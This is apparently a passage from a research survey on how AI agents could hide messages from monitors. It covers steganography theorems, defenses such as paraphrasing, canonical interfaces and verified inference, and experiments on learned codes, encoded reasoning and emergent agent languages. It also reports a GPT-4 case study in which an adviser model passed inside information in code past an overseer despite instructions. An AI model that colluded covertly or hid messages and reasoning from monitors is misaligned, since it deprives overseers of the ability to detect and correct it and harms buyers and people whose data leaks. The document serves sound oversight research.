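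The first condition is that the receiver has a secret that the monitor lacks. Otherwise, the monitor can decode every message just as the receiver does and check whether the decoded name matches the supplier that wins. The secret can be a key shared in advance or a private key that one agent generates. In practice, a method unfamiliar to the monitor can also serve as a secret, but no theorem guarantees that it will stay hidden, and the monitor may learn it from examples.

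Copies of the same model can sometimes settle on the same coding scheme without discussing it, but that scheme is not a secret key, because a monitor can put the same question to another copy. Motwani and colleagues told GPT-4, a model from 2023, that it was coordinating with a copy of itself and had to settle on a complex coding scheme without prior discussion. The copies agreed 20% of the time at the least random setting and 16% at a more random one. Something buried in a model's weights could be secret from a marketplace that has no access to the model, but hardly from the company that trained it.

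Agents also need messages that honest agents would word unpredictably, and they need more room for hidden bits if they don't already share a key. A common elliptic-curve key exchange sends 512 bits in total, while ML-KEM-768, a version of the new standard designed to resist quantum computers, sends 18,176. At two hidden bits per bid, the elliptic-curve exchange would take 256 bids and ML-KEM-768 would take 9,088, before any allowance for errors. Agents that write long paragraphs could finish in far fewer messages. For the four colluding suppliers, who have only two bits to send per auction, secretly agreeing on a key could be much more work than using it.

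Third, the sender needs good samples of the cover distribution, because the proofs compare coded messages with the sender's model of honest writing. If a monitor can tell that model's output from real honest bids with an advantage of 0.1, it can tell the coded bids from honest ones with nearly the same advantage. Instructions to collude may themselves change how an agent writes, but to be safe from detection it must write as it would have without them.

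Finally, concealment takes computation. In *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) studied a sender that can draw samples of honest messages but otherwise knows only how unpredictable they are. They proved that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of bits it hides in each message. Intuitively, the sender has to keep drawing honest messages until one happens to carry the right bits, which takes about four samples for two bits and about a million for 20. If each bid is 300 words long, hiding 20 bits in one bid means generating about 300 million words, and whoever pays for the model would notice.

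Dedić and colleagues also gave a scheme that nearly matches their lower bound, so a sender with no other knowledge can come close to the bound but not beat it. But the bound is weak protection against patient colluders, who can send the same 20 bits over ten bids, two bits at a time, with about 40 drafts in total. The bound limits an agent that can only write several drafts and pick one. It does not apply to software that can read a model's probability for each next word, because those probabilities give far more information about the channel than its entropy does. Zamir's scheme and the ones that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested use these probabilities, so the bound does not limit them.

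### Whether a model would find such a scheme

All of these theorems are about what some pair of programs could do. They give no probability that a language model would come up with such a program, or run it correctly if it did.

Two firms that wanted their agents to collude could agree on a key by phone and give it to the agents, which could then coordinate secretly without the firms having to call each other before every auction. The 2002 theorem already covers this case. The results for agents without a shared secret matter most when nobody at either firm is involved, which is also when the theorems make the strongest assumptions about the agents.

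Two agents working unaided would have to settle on the same protocol, and each would then have to carry out exact cryptographic calculations. AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, scrambles each block of data in at least ten rounds. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, so one arithmetic error makes the result useless. An agent that can run code could do the calculation instantly, but the operator can log what it runs. An agent that can't run code would have to do the work in its written reasoning, where a monitor might see it, or entirely within the model's internal calculations. It would also have to steer its wording precisely without controlling the software that picks each word.

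Agents can communicate covertly by much cruder means. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), language-model agents given no codebook learned to communicate covertly through repeated interaction. No security proof covers a code learned this way, because a monitor that watched the same interactions and their results might learn it too.

Neither fact settles the matter. The theorems show that no efficient monitor can catch every code by reading messages, and they would hold even if no model ever used such a code. A monitor that catches every code today's agents invent has still not been tested against the kind the theorems describe.

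### The assumptions behind the proofs

The results need different things to be hard.

| Result | What the agents start with | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | A secret key as long as everything they hide | Nothing |
| Hopper and colleagues | A short shared key | Reversing a one-way function |
| Zamir | A short shared key | Reversing a one-way function |
| von Ahn and Hopper | A public key, or nothing | A problem that supports public-key cryptography |
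| Vaikuntanathan and Zamir | Nothing | A problem that supports key exchange with random-looking messages and tolerance for errors |

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, one of the central open problems in mathematics. Most cryptographers believe they exist because many candidates have survived decades of attack. Public-key cryptography needs hard problems with more structure, and there are fewer candidates for these. Newer tools can rest on more recent assumptions. For example, one construction in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* relies on the "planted hyperloop" assumption, which dates from 2023.

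One-way functions may exist even if public-key cryptography does not. The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo named that hypothetical world *Minicrypt*. Agents in Minicrypt could still hide messages with a key they already shared, but agents without a shared secret could not create one while a monitor read their messages. An operator could then prevent this kind of concealment by ensuring that agents never received a common key.

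AI systems have made it less hypothetical that the cryptography behind these proofs could be broken. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack versions of AES with fewer rounds than the real cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The hiding theorems don't need signatures, and full AES, an obvious choice for implementing a shared-key scheme, remains unbroken. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought it an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, since the world was already replacing its public-key methods. Green made exceptions for two cases, one where AI undermines every hard problem and one where we live in Minicrypt, a world with one-way functions but no public-key cryptography.

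On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found, while testing unreleased models, weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of those standards.

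The companies' remedy is a faster move to post-quantum standards, which replace older methods of key exchange and signature, so the weaknesses are probably in those older public-key methods. Outsiders cannot check this inference. As Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a full attack is easy to verify when its discoverers share the code, and here they have shared nothing.

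If the inference is right, the shared-key results of Hopper and colleagues and of Zamir are unaffected. In 2004, public-key schemes typically relied on the hardness of problems such as factoring and discrete logarithms, so a version of von Ahn and Hopper's protocol built on an affected problem would lose its guarantee. Their general approach would still work as long as some suitable problem remained hard. No public information indicates whether the weaknesses affect the problems behind Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's constructions.

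A broken assumption would also help monitors detect messages sent earlier. A computationally hidden message is safe only while the problem behind it remains hard, unlike a perfectly hidden one, which stays hidden forever. An operator that keeps its agents' transcripts could retest them years later for any scheme whose assumption had since failed.

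## Proofs about limiting what messages can carry

Cachin's bound and Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's theorem both concern a monitor that only reads messages. A defender that carries the messages can also change them, and one that runs the agents can control how they write. Concealment depends on honest agents being able to word a message in several ways, so a defender can limit how many hidden bits get through by restricting the wording, whether or not anyone detects a code. The restriction also gives honest agents less choice in how they word their messages.

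### Rewriting messages

The mildest measure is to have another model *paraphrase* every message before delivering it. Motwani and colleagues treat writing as two steps: an agent first picks a meaning and then picks words for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and draws the words afresh, so the wording that arrives has no connection to the wording the sender chose. They prove that a message can then carry at most

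H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

hidden bits, where M is the meaning and H(M) is its Shannon entropy. Suppose a supplier's agent could equally well open with any of eight questions about the order. Its choice of question can carry three bits, however thoroughly the paraphraser rewrites the sentence.

This ceiling applies to agents that choose each meaning as often as honest agents do. If honest agents ask one of the eight questions 90% of the time and split the rest equally among the other seven, the ceiling falls to about 0.75 bits. A colluding agent could still send three bits by asking all eight equally often, but a passive monitor could detect the change in frequencies. Motwani and colleagues doubt that any real code would reach the ceiling, partly because one sentence can have several meanings. For example, "She has wings" might describe a bird or be a metaphor.

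Some codes are entirely in a message's meaning. Paraphrasing would not have removed the codes that bidders put in their prices in the 1996 radio licence auction, because a paraphraser must keep prices unchanged, and three free digits of a price can carry almost ten bits.

A defender could also change the meaning of messages, for example by reordering the steps an agent proposes. But the order may depend on events the defender cannot see, in which case the defender cannot tell whether the order hides a message or the task requires it. Motwani and colleagues warn that such changes can also leave the agents with different records of their conversation, which harms the task. Even paraphrasing that preserves meaning adds delay.

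Unlike the ideal paraphraser, real ones also tend to keep some of the original wording, and the theorem sets no limit on what survives in that case. Codes survived paraphrasing in an experiment by Mathew and colleagues. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that codes carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning steps survived a strong paraphraser better than codes carried by keywords, although a paraphraser that knew the strategy could block much of the hidden communication.

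### Restricting messages to the task's answer

If the receiver needs only a short answer, the defender can discard the message's wording. Pandey and colleagues put a program between the two agents in their incident-routing task. The program reads each message with the same parser the receiver uses to find which of the 16 routes the message names. It then passes on one fixed string for that route, or a fixed rejection string if the message names no valid route. They call this a *canonical interface*. Because the receiver acts only on the route, its decisions stay the same, including the wrong ones, and none changed across 57,344 test comparisons.

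With 17 possible strings, a message can carry at most log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits. Most of that is the route itself, which the receiver is supposed to learn. To limit the rest, Pandey and colleagues use the fact that a correct message now contains nothing except the route. Someone who already knows the right route can learn about the private record only from when the sender makes mistakes. Let B be a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the correct route R, let C be the string that the interface passes on, and let ε be the share of incidents that the sender misroutes. Then

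I(B; C | R) ≤ 2ε.

The left side of the inequality is the mutual information between the private bit and the message, for a reader who knows the correct route. It holds for every sender, including one that shares a secret key with the receiver.

The selecting sender misrouted 115 of 8,192 incidents, or 1.4%. The ceiling is therefore 2 × 0.014 = 0.028 bits per message, or 0.033 if the error rate is at the top of its 95% confidence range. The decoder had recovered the bit every time before the interface was added, but with the interface in place it was right in 49.95% of rounds, which is no better than guessing.

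Over 10,000 messages that each concern a fresh private bit, the interface limits the sender to leaking at most 280 bits, whereas the same sender could leak nearly all 10,000 without it. Leaking 280 bits would send about 140 of the messages to the wrong route, so on average the sender misroutes at least one incident for every two bits it leaks. To leak faster, the sender has to make more mistakes, and an operator that checks a sample of the routings can see the error rate rise.

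The ceiling is higher for private information that isn't a single balanced bit. At the same error rate, the limits are as follows.

| What the limit covers | Bits per message | Bits over 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the route | 4.09 | 40,900 |
| All private information apart from the route | 0.163 | 1,630 |
| One balanced private bit per message | 0.028 | 280 |

A secret that stays the same across messages gets less protection. If every message came from an agent that had read the same diagnosis, the limits on leakage for 36 messages would add up to one bit, which is the entire secret. Pandey and colleagues leave senders that adapt over a longer exchange to future work.

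The main drawback is that the receiver gets only the answer. That is fine for a routing desk but useless for a code reviewer who has to explain what is wrong with a program. Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text.

The 2ε limit also requires the task to have a correct answer. A bid has none, because a supplier may ask any price. A procurement platform can only reduce the number of possible bids, for example by making suppliers choose from eight preset prices. A price could then carry three bits, which is still enough to identify one of four suppliers.

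### Taking randomness away from the sender

Cryptographers met a version of this problem in games with private information, such as poker. Players who don't trust a dealer can run a cryptographic protocol that deals the cards. But the protocol's messages contain random numbers, and cheating players can use those numbers to secretly send each other signals that they could not have passed through a human dealer.

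In 2005 Matt Lepinski, Silvio Micali and abhi shelat introduced *collusion-free protocols*, in which players can coordinate no better than they could if an honest dealer ran the game. The players commit to their randomness at the start, and after that each player has only one valid message at each step, which the others can check. The protocols rely on physical tools such as sealed envelopes, which agents on a network don't have. They also leave players free to signal through their moves, as the bidders did in 1996.

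*Cryptographic reverse firewalls*, which Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced in 2015, need no envelopes. A reverse firewall stops a compromised computer from leaking secrets to the outside world, whereas an ordinary firewall protects the computer from outside threats. The reverse firewall sits on the connection and mixes its own randomness into each message the computer sends.

For example, in ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key method, the sender encrypts m under the public key h by picking a random number r and sending the pair (gʳ, m·hʳ), where g is a public constant. A compromised sender could choose r so that the pair also carries a hidden message. The firewall picks its own random s and multiplies the two parts by gˢ and hˢ, which gives (gʳ⁺ˢ, m·hʳ⁺ˢ). The receiver still decrypts this to m, but r + s is random however the sender chose r. The firewall needs only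 the public key, so its owner learns nothing about m.

The method works because the mathematics defines exactly which pairs encrypt the same m. English has no exact definition of which sentences mean the same thing, so a paraphraser can only approximate a reverse firewall. A canonical interface avoids the problem by allowing only one wording for each answer.

### Checking which model wrote a message

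The software that turns a language model's probabilities into words picks each *token* (a word or piece of a word) with a random number generator, which starts from a value called the *seed*. Given the same model, preceding text and seed, the software should pick the same token again, so an operator can rerun the model to check whether it produced a message. This is called *verified inference* (inference means running a trained model). It is a defense against the tampered software that the most secure hiding schemes rely on.

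*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check against an attacker who has taken over a company's servers. The attacker tries to steal the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) by hiding them in ordinary replies to users. The company logs every input, output and seed. A separate server then reruns a random sample with a trusted copy of the model and flags tokens that an untampered run would have been unlikely to produce. The server can check all the tokens of a logged reply in a single pass, which takes much less computation than generating the reply again.

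Even without tampering, rerunning a model doesn't always produce the same tokens. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which occasionally changes which token is chosen. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens could change this way. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide information only in those tokens.

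If each of those positions allows two tokens, the bound is about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token reply. The proof of this bound assumes that the receiver doesn't know the seed and that the attacker has little time to search for replies with more open positions. A looser bound, based on the number of replies the check would accept, covers receivers that know the seed.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, the check cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the logs, compromise the checking server, predict which replies it will check or send information through timing.

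Slowing a thief down by a factor of 200 matters when the thief is trying to send a terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. It does less to stop colluding suppliers, who need only two bits per auction. The 10 bits that might still fit in one reply could name the winners of five auctions.

The seed also has to come from someone other than the sender. If the selecting sender described by Pandey and colleagues could choose both the seed and the reply, a rerun would still confirm that the model had produced that reply.

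Rival firms won't hand over their models to be rerun. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle confirm that a supplier's declared model wrote a bid. But according to Rinberg and colleagues, such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. At 1,000 seconds per token, the proof for a 400-token bid would take more than four days.

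Proofs that use fewer resources establish less. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) ties an agent's output to its declared configuration, typically using less than three times the resources of an ordinary call to a model service, but assumes that the service runs the model it advertises. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) checks a message's format and general type without revealing its content, which adds less than 4.14% to communication overhead. A coded bid could pass this check because it is still a well-formed bid.

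Checks that rerun the declared model cannot rule out a code that the model has learned. If training has given two suppliers' models a shared convention, the declared model will write the coded bid, and a rerun with the same seed will reproduce it exactly. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge the equivalent gap in their scheme, which does not protect against a model whose intended behaviour includes revealing its weights.

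Controlling the seed does not remove every source of randomness. Motwani and colleagues prove that a large enough network can compute random-looking numbers from its own inputs if those inputs are sufficiently unique. The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not whether training would produce one.

Inspecting the weights may not reveal a learned code either. Motwani and colleagues warn that someone could plant a hidden behaviour that a monitor cannot find even with full access to the weights, and that further training may fail to remove it. They suggest verifying where the weights came from. Where the task allows a canonical interface, it protects better, because it limits what messages can carry however the sender acquired its code.

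### When a few bits are enough

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) questions whether limiting how much information messages can carry protects anyone. It starts from a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. A program that processes a customer's confidential data and sends a bill to the program's owner could hide some of the data in the amount billed. Lampson suggested that if designers can't close such a channel, they should reduce its capacity as far as they can.

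Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents, unlike ordinary programs, have a reason to leak the most damaging part of a record first. Two such agents can, on this argument, separately work out which fact matters most, so they don't need the channel to agree on it and can use all its remaining capacity to send that fact. One bit is enough to reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

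The argument applies directly to the 280-bit limit, which depends on the average error rate, because a sender can choose where to make its errors. If only one record in 10,000 is worth leaking, a single deliberate mistake could reveal a fact about that record to a reader who knew the right route, and an operator would see one more error among roughly 140.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that a capacity limit restricts harm if the sender isn't strategic, or if the agents cannot settle on the same damaging fact. The limit also works if the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact, but that is hard to achieve when the fact is rare.

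A disease that affects one patient in a thousand has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. The general ceiling of 0.163 bits per message is about 14 times higher, and the routing error rate would have to fall from 1.4% to about 0.07% to bring the ceiling below 0.011 bits. It is much easier to keep the ceiling below what the harm requires when the harm depends on many bits, as in the theft of a model's weights.

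Better monitors may not restore the link between how much information agents exchange and how much harm they can do. Schroeder de Witt expects more capable overseers to improve mainly at reading messages and narrowing channels, while more capable agents get better at using whatever remains to coordinate their actions. Agents that can authenticate each other would also defeat an overseer that poses as a fellow colluder to test them. The note offers no measurements to support these arguments about future capabilities, but its main point doesn't need any because one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

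A defender can respond by setting limits based on the decisions that the bits determine. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that a security argument should establish which coordinated actions the agents can still carry out and how bad the worst of them would be. On the procurement platform, any usable bidding form can carry two bits. But suppose the competitive price is $100,000 and the buyer can always get the same goods elsewhere for $110,000. Collusion then costs the buyer at most $10,000 per auction, however much the suppliers tell each other.

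Similarly, an assistant that never receives a diagnosis, or anything correlated with it, cannot leak it through any code. But with such limits, the buyer has to keep a second source available, and the assistant can do less because it has only a partial record. The limits also cover only harms that someone anticipated.

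## Experiments on whether language models form hidden codes

What an experiment can show about whether language models form hidden codes depends on how much the researchers supply. If they give the agents a code, a message and an instruction to hide the message, success shows that the agents can use a code. A code that appears when the researchers supply only a task and a reward is evidence about whether agents might form one without being asked.

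### Codes on request

Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 did best, though unevenly. It could write text in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and read it back 92% of the time. With a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, it succeeded only 54% of the time. It couldn't do shared-key encryption without a tool for running code. When two copies had to choose a simple coding scheme without discussing it, they chose the same one about 56% of the time.

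In the test closest to real collusion, Motwani and colleagues had one agent try to pass a hidden message to another while an overseer model read their messages. GPT-4 agents succeeded undetected about 26% of the time. The researchers concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that generation. They also saw signs that colluding agents were gaining an advantage as models improved, even when the overseer was equally capable.

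One case study explored whether GPT-4 would be willing to communicate in code. The model played an investment adviser that held inside information, had instructions not to share it and knew that an overseer was reading its replies. It refused to give a tip until the user supplied some shared knowledge that could serve as a codebook and that the overseer apparently lacked, and then it passed on the information in code. A single scenario can't show how often models would do this, and GPT-4 did it here only after the user supplied the basis for a code.

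Zolkowski and colleagues tested newer models in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). Under ordinary conditions, the models could not hide a short message without a monitor noticing. They succeeded when the researchers gave them a scratchpad that the monitor could not read and let them coordinate on an encoding scheme. An operator that runs both agents can deny them an unmonitored scratchpad by logging everything they write, but a procurement platform can't, because each supplier's agent generates its reasoning on the supplier's own computers.

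Most of these studies scored a code by whether the receiver's answer matched the sender's message. A wrong answer could mean that the sender never hid the message or that the receiver failed to find it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, measured these two failures separately. They gave a model an ordinary request, such as one for travel advice, along with a private message and one of six encoding rules. A second copy of the model received the request, the reply and the rule, and had to recover the message. A conventional program, which was given the message, checked whether it could be reconstructed from the reply. Three models each wrote 400 replies under each rule, for a total of 7,200.

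Two of the rules specified where the sender had to put each letter of the message, either at the start of every sentence or at the start of every other sentence. The models differed widely in how well they followed these rules.

| Model | Every sentence (of 400) | Every other sentence (of 400) | Message found in a pattern the rule did not prescribe (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 374 | 338 | 675 |
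| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 221 | 262 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 210 | 17 | 8 |

GPT-5.4-mini's performance fell sharply under the second rule, mostly because its replies were too short. A message of L letters needs at least 2L − 1 sentences, and 337 of its 400 replies had fewer.

The last column matters more to a defender. Under one of the other rules, Gemini recovered the message from 331 of its own 400 replies, but the checking program at first found no message in the expected form in any of them. Tailor and colleagues then examined the replies and added procedures to detect patterns in word lengths and first letters. Across all the rules and models, these procedures reconstructed messages from 706 replies, nearly all of them Gemini's. They call the finding exploratory because they added the procedures after examining the replies, but the same procedures produced no matches in a test that paired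 1,500 replies with unrelated messages. A monitor that knows a code and checks for its usual form can therefore miss the same code in another form.

Using a language model as the reader doesn't reliably solve this. Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 replies, in which word lengths carried the message, along with the encoding rule. Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of the replies, which may have helped it. On a mixed set of 72 replies, instructions on how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. GPT reconstructed all 72 messages when it was given the symbols, so its difficulty was in extracting them. A monitor model's failure to find a code is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one, even when the monitor knows the rule.

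A receiver can also recover a hidden message when one letter is wrong. When Tailor and colleagues edited replies to change one letter of the hidden message, for example from "me" to "ne", Gemini returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the edited one in only four. It was probably correcting an apparent typing error, since it returned the new message in 48 of 49 cases when the edit replaced the whole message. Small errors by a sender or small changes by a defender may therefore not be enough to break a code.

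The 7,200 replies show what models can write and read when instructed to. Tailor and colleagues did not test whether a monitor would have noticed anything odd about the replies. They also used each company's smaller, cheaper models, so the scores probably understate what the strongest models can do.

### Codes from training pressure

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew and colleagues (2024) created the incentive that Motwani and colleagues had described in theory. Two agents earned a reward when the receiver used information that only the sender had been given, and an overseer penalized them if it caught the sender passing that information on. Together, the reward and the penalty led the agents to develop simple codes without being told to.

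Mathew and colleagues got this result both by changing the models' weights with reinforcement learning and by keeping the weights fixed while separate learner models used the results of past rounds to rewrite the agents' instructions. Codes could survive both an overseer that read the messages and a paraphraser that reworded them.

The experiment showed that ordinary optimization can find a code when the environment rewards using one. But the researchers designed the environment to do so, and the agents had only a little information to convey. The experiment does not show how often commercial training creates the same combination of incentives by accident. The second method also relied on outside learners to improve the agents' strategies, which agents in deployment may not have.

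A single model under similar pressure also changes how it writes. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The researchers chose tasks on which written reasoning helped a great deal, and trained models on the reward

r = r_task − p_CoT,

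where r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and p_CoT is a penalty for using particular strings that would normally carry information the task required. The models learned to substitute other strings and went on solving the problems in the same way. When the forbidden strings belonged to a larger class, the models also encoded members of the class that they had not met in training.

The penalty came from a fixed rule that looked for listed strings, which is about the easiest kind of monitor to get past, since a substitute only has to avoid the list and doesn't have to look natural. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) classifies this as *encoded reasoning*, in which a model works through a problem in a form that outsiders can't read but that isn't disguised. Mathew and colleagues produced *steganographic messaging*, which hides a known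 piece of information in other text. *Steganographic reasoning* combines the two, with the model carrying out its calculation in text that looks like something else.

The 2026 paper compared how easily models learned these skills under three elicitation methods, and steganographic reasoning was the hardest to learn. According to the paper, there was no known earlier demonstration of it. The nearest was a test in which a model kept track of a yes-or-no value through a few updates. Steganographic reasoning is plausibly harder because each step of a calculation depends on the one before, so the model has to keep an innocent text going while the hidden calculation determines what it must encode next. By contrast, a sender that already knows its message can place it wherever it fits.

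This is reassuring for an operator worried that a model will plan something elaborate in disguised writing, but less so for one worried about collusion, because colluding agents only need to send each other messages. The four suppliers' agents could work out, inside their models or on private scratchpads, whose turn it was to win, and send only the two-bit answer.

In *Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention*, presented at ICML 2026, Liu trained the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B to hide one bit in its reasoning and then recover it. The same weights served as sender and receiver. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the receiver recovered the bit perfectly in all ten runs, each with a different random seed.

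The receiver could have reached a perfect score by learning the bit through a leak in the set-up, so Liu ran controls in which the sender could not see the bit but training still gave positive rewards. Accuracy in the controls averaged 0.550, with a spread of 0.125, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The reported p-value for the difference is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, the smallest this kind of test can give with ten runs on each side, so every run in which the sender saw the bit scored higher than every control. These controls matter because Liu's earlier runs, which Liu does not use as primary evidence, had faults in both the code and the controls.

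Liu expressly does not claim that the model evaded a monitor, that its covert communication was robust, or that collusion would emerge in deployed agents. The prompt asked the model to hide a message, so training taught it a skill but did not test its motives. The sender and receiver also shared one set of weights, which makes it much easier for them to agree on a code than it would be for two companies' models. The experiment adds evidence that a model can learn this skill quickly, since 20 training steps were enough.

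Training can also produce a private code between two models even when there is nothing to hide and no overseer to avoid. A *natural language autoencoder* is a tool for interpreting a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. One model, the verbaliser, writes a short English explanation of a set of activations. A second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activations from the explanation. Training rewards the pair for a close reproduction. Developers hope people can use the explanations to learn what the original model was doing.

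Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the reward doesn't depend on the words having their ordinary meanings. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "buyer" and "seller" in every explanation and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but a person reading the explanations would mistake the buyer for the seller. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect such a change. The same reasoning applies to any two agents whose success depends only on understanding each other.

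Denamganaï tested for private conventions in publicly released autoencoders for two models. If a verbaliser and its own reconstructor share a private convention, a reconstructor trained outside the pair should do worse on the verbaliser's explanations. The outside reconstructor did no worse on explanations of Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemma-3-12B, the verbaliser's own reconstructor did better, at least when the candidate descriptions appeared in their original wording, so that pair had developed a private convention to some extent.

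Yet the main problem was inaccurate explanations, not the convention. Denamganaï asked monitors to pick a true account of a conversation from among fluent false ones, and scaled each monitor's score so that 0% was its result with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. A language model that read the transcript scored 92% to 100%. The same model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The explanations usually identified the right conversation but got its details wrong, both for Gemma and for Qwen, where the test had found no private convention.

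These autoencoders are tools whose two halves never pursue a goal together in the world. The test with an outside reader still applies to agents, but its results should be interpreted cautiously, because an outsider who can't extract the truth from a message may be facing a code or may just be reading bad English prose.

### Codes from efficiency and repeated contact

In GlossoGen, a platform for studying how agents' language changes, the agents worked under time pressure. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes the platform's main scenario, in which an alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. A stranger at its side can see the symptoms, and a doctor on the phone knows the medicine. Neither can treat the patient alone, and it gets sicker the longer they spend communicating. By default the agents cannot run code or reach anything outside the simulation, so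 they have only their messages to work with.

*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) reports that agents that began in plain English shortened one instruction over repeated rounds from a full sentence to five characters, "@D8fB", which the other agent still understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to encode anything, and they had no one to hide from. Five keyboard characters can distinguish about 7.7 billion messages, far more than a simulated doctor needs.

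In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that agents invented a language only when they were under pressure to be brief, ran on strong models, and had a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could discuss what had gone wrong and agree on conventions. Newcomers learned an existing language just by taking part in its use, including newcomers on weaker models that could not have created one.

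Stengel-Eskin and colleagues regard the result as a case of language evolution. The messages were compositional, meaning that their parts kept their meaning when agents combined them in new ways. The agents also formed new words from existing pieces, and the messages became so unlike English that people could not understand them. But English is also compositional and builds words from pieces, so a notation that abbreviated English piece by piece would show the same features.

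A monitor may not need to distinguish a new language from abbreviated English. If the parts of messages keep their meanings, a glossary of those parts can decode new messages, whereas an arbitrary codebook would need an entry for every message. The postmortems are probably the best place to start building the glossary, because the agents settled there what their signs would mean. An operator that kept only the working messages would lose this evidence.

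The experiment used a narrow, repetitive task with an explicit penalty for talking, and the agents' languages would be useless for anything that had to escape notice. It doesn't show how quickly agents' language would drift in an office job with varied work and people reading their messages. But the incentive to be brief is common, since companies pay for model output by the token and long messages slow agents down. Some researchers want agents to develop terser languages. The method in *When LLMs Develop Languages* has several agents propose compact symbolic notations for reasoning, then keeps the ones that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. The designers deliberately set aside human readability.

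Models that communicate repeatedly can develop a much less visible code. In *Despite Instructions*, the strongest model pairs came to share confidential findings almost perfectly through messages that a monitor had approved, although other pairs failed.

### Unreadable and inconspicuous codes

Codes can defeat oversight by being unreadable or by going unnoticed. Anyone who sees "@D8fB" in a log knows they can't read it, but a reply that spells out a name through its word lengths looks like ordinary travel advice. A detector suited to one kind of code can be useless against the other.

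An unreadable code is easy to flag, but the same check will also flag product codes, file names and harmless abbreviations. If a company has adopted a compact notation to save money, it will trigger false alarms constantly. The operator has to work out what a flagged message means before deciding whether it matters. The operator could ask the agent for a translation, but the agent might get it wrong or lie, and the autoencoder results show that a fluent explanation in English can be false.

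A better way to check a translation is to see whether it predicts what the receiver does next. If the glossary translates "@D8fB" as an instruction to cool the patient, and the doctor's partner then cools the patient, that supports the entry. A monitor could also learn the language from its use, as GlossoGen's weaker models did. But those newcomers took part in the exchange, which a passive monitor can't do, so it might learn more slowly or not at all.

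Detecting an inconspicuous code requires evidence from outside the text, such as the sender's private inputs or the receiver's later actions. A monitor could also use Denamganaï's test to check whether the agent's regular partner learns more from a message than an equally capable stranger does. An advantage for the partner doesn't prove that there is a code, since colleagues who have worked together for months also understand each other's ordinary remarks better. All these comparisons need many messages, while a monitor can flag unreadable text from the first message.

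The two kinds of code also require messages of different lengths. Five characters were enough for the Veyru's doctor, but under the rule that used every other sentence, hiding a five-letter word takes at least nine sentences. Pressure to save tokens therefore favours codes that a monitor can easily see. GlossoGen's agents had no reason to write longer messages, so their success at inventing a language is weak evidence of whether agents would do so to hide a code.

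Penalizing strange text during training can make hidden codes harder to detect. The agents may return to plain English, as the operator intends, or they may find a substitute that doesn't trigger the penalty, as the models did when a rule banned certain strings from their reasoning. If the monitor penalizes anything unnatural, the substitutes that survive would be the ones that look natural. Training a monitor and the agents against each other makes this problem worse. An operator that uses its strangeness detector only to raise alarms, and keeps its scores out of the agents' reward, has less control over how the agents write, but the detector still works on the codes they are most likely to develop by accident.

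## Experiments with monitors that see only messages and behaviour

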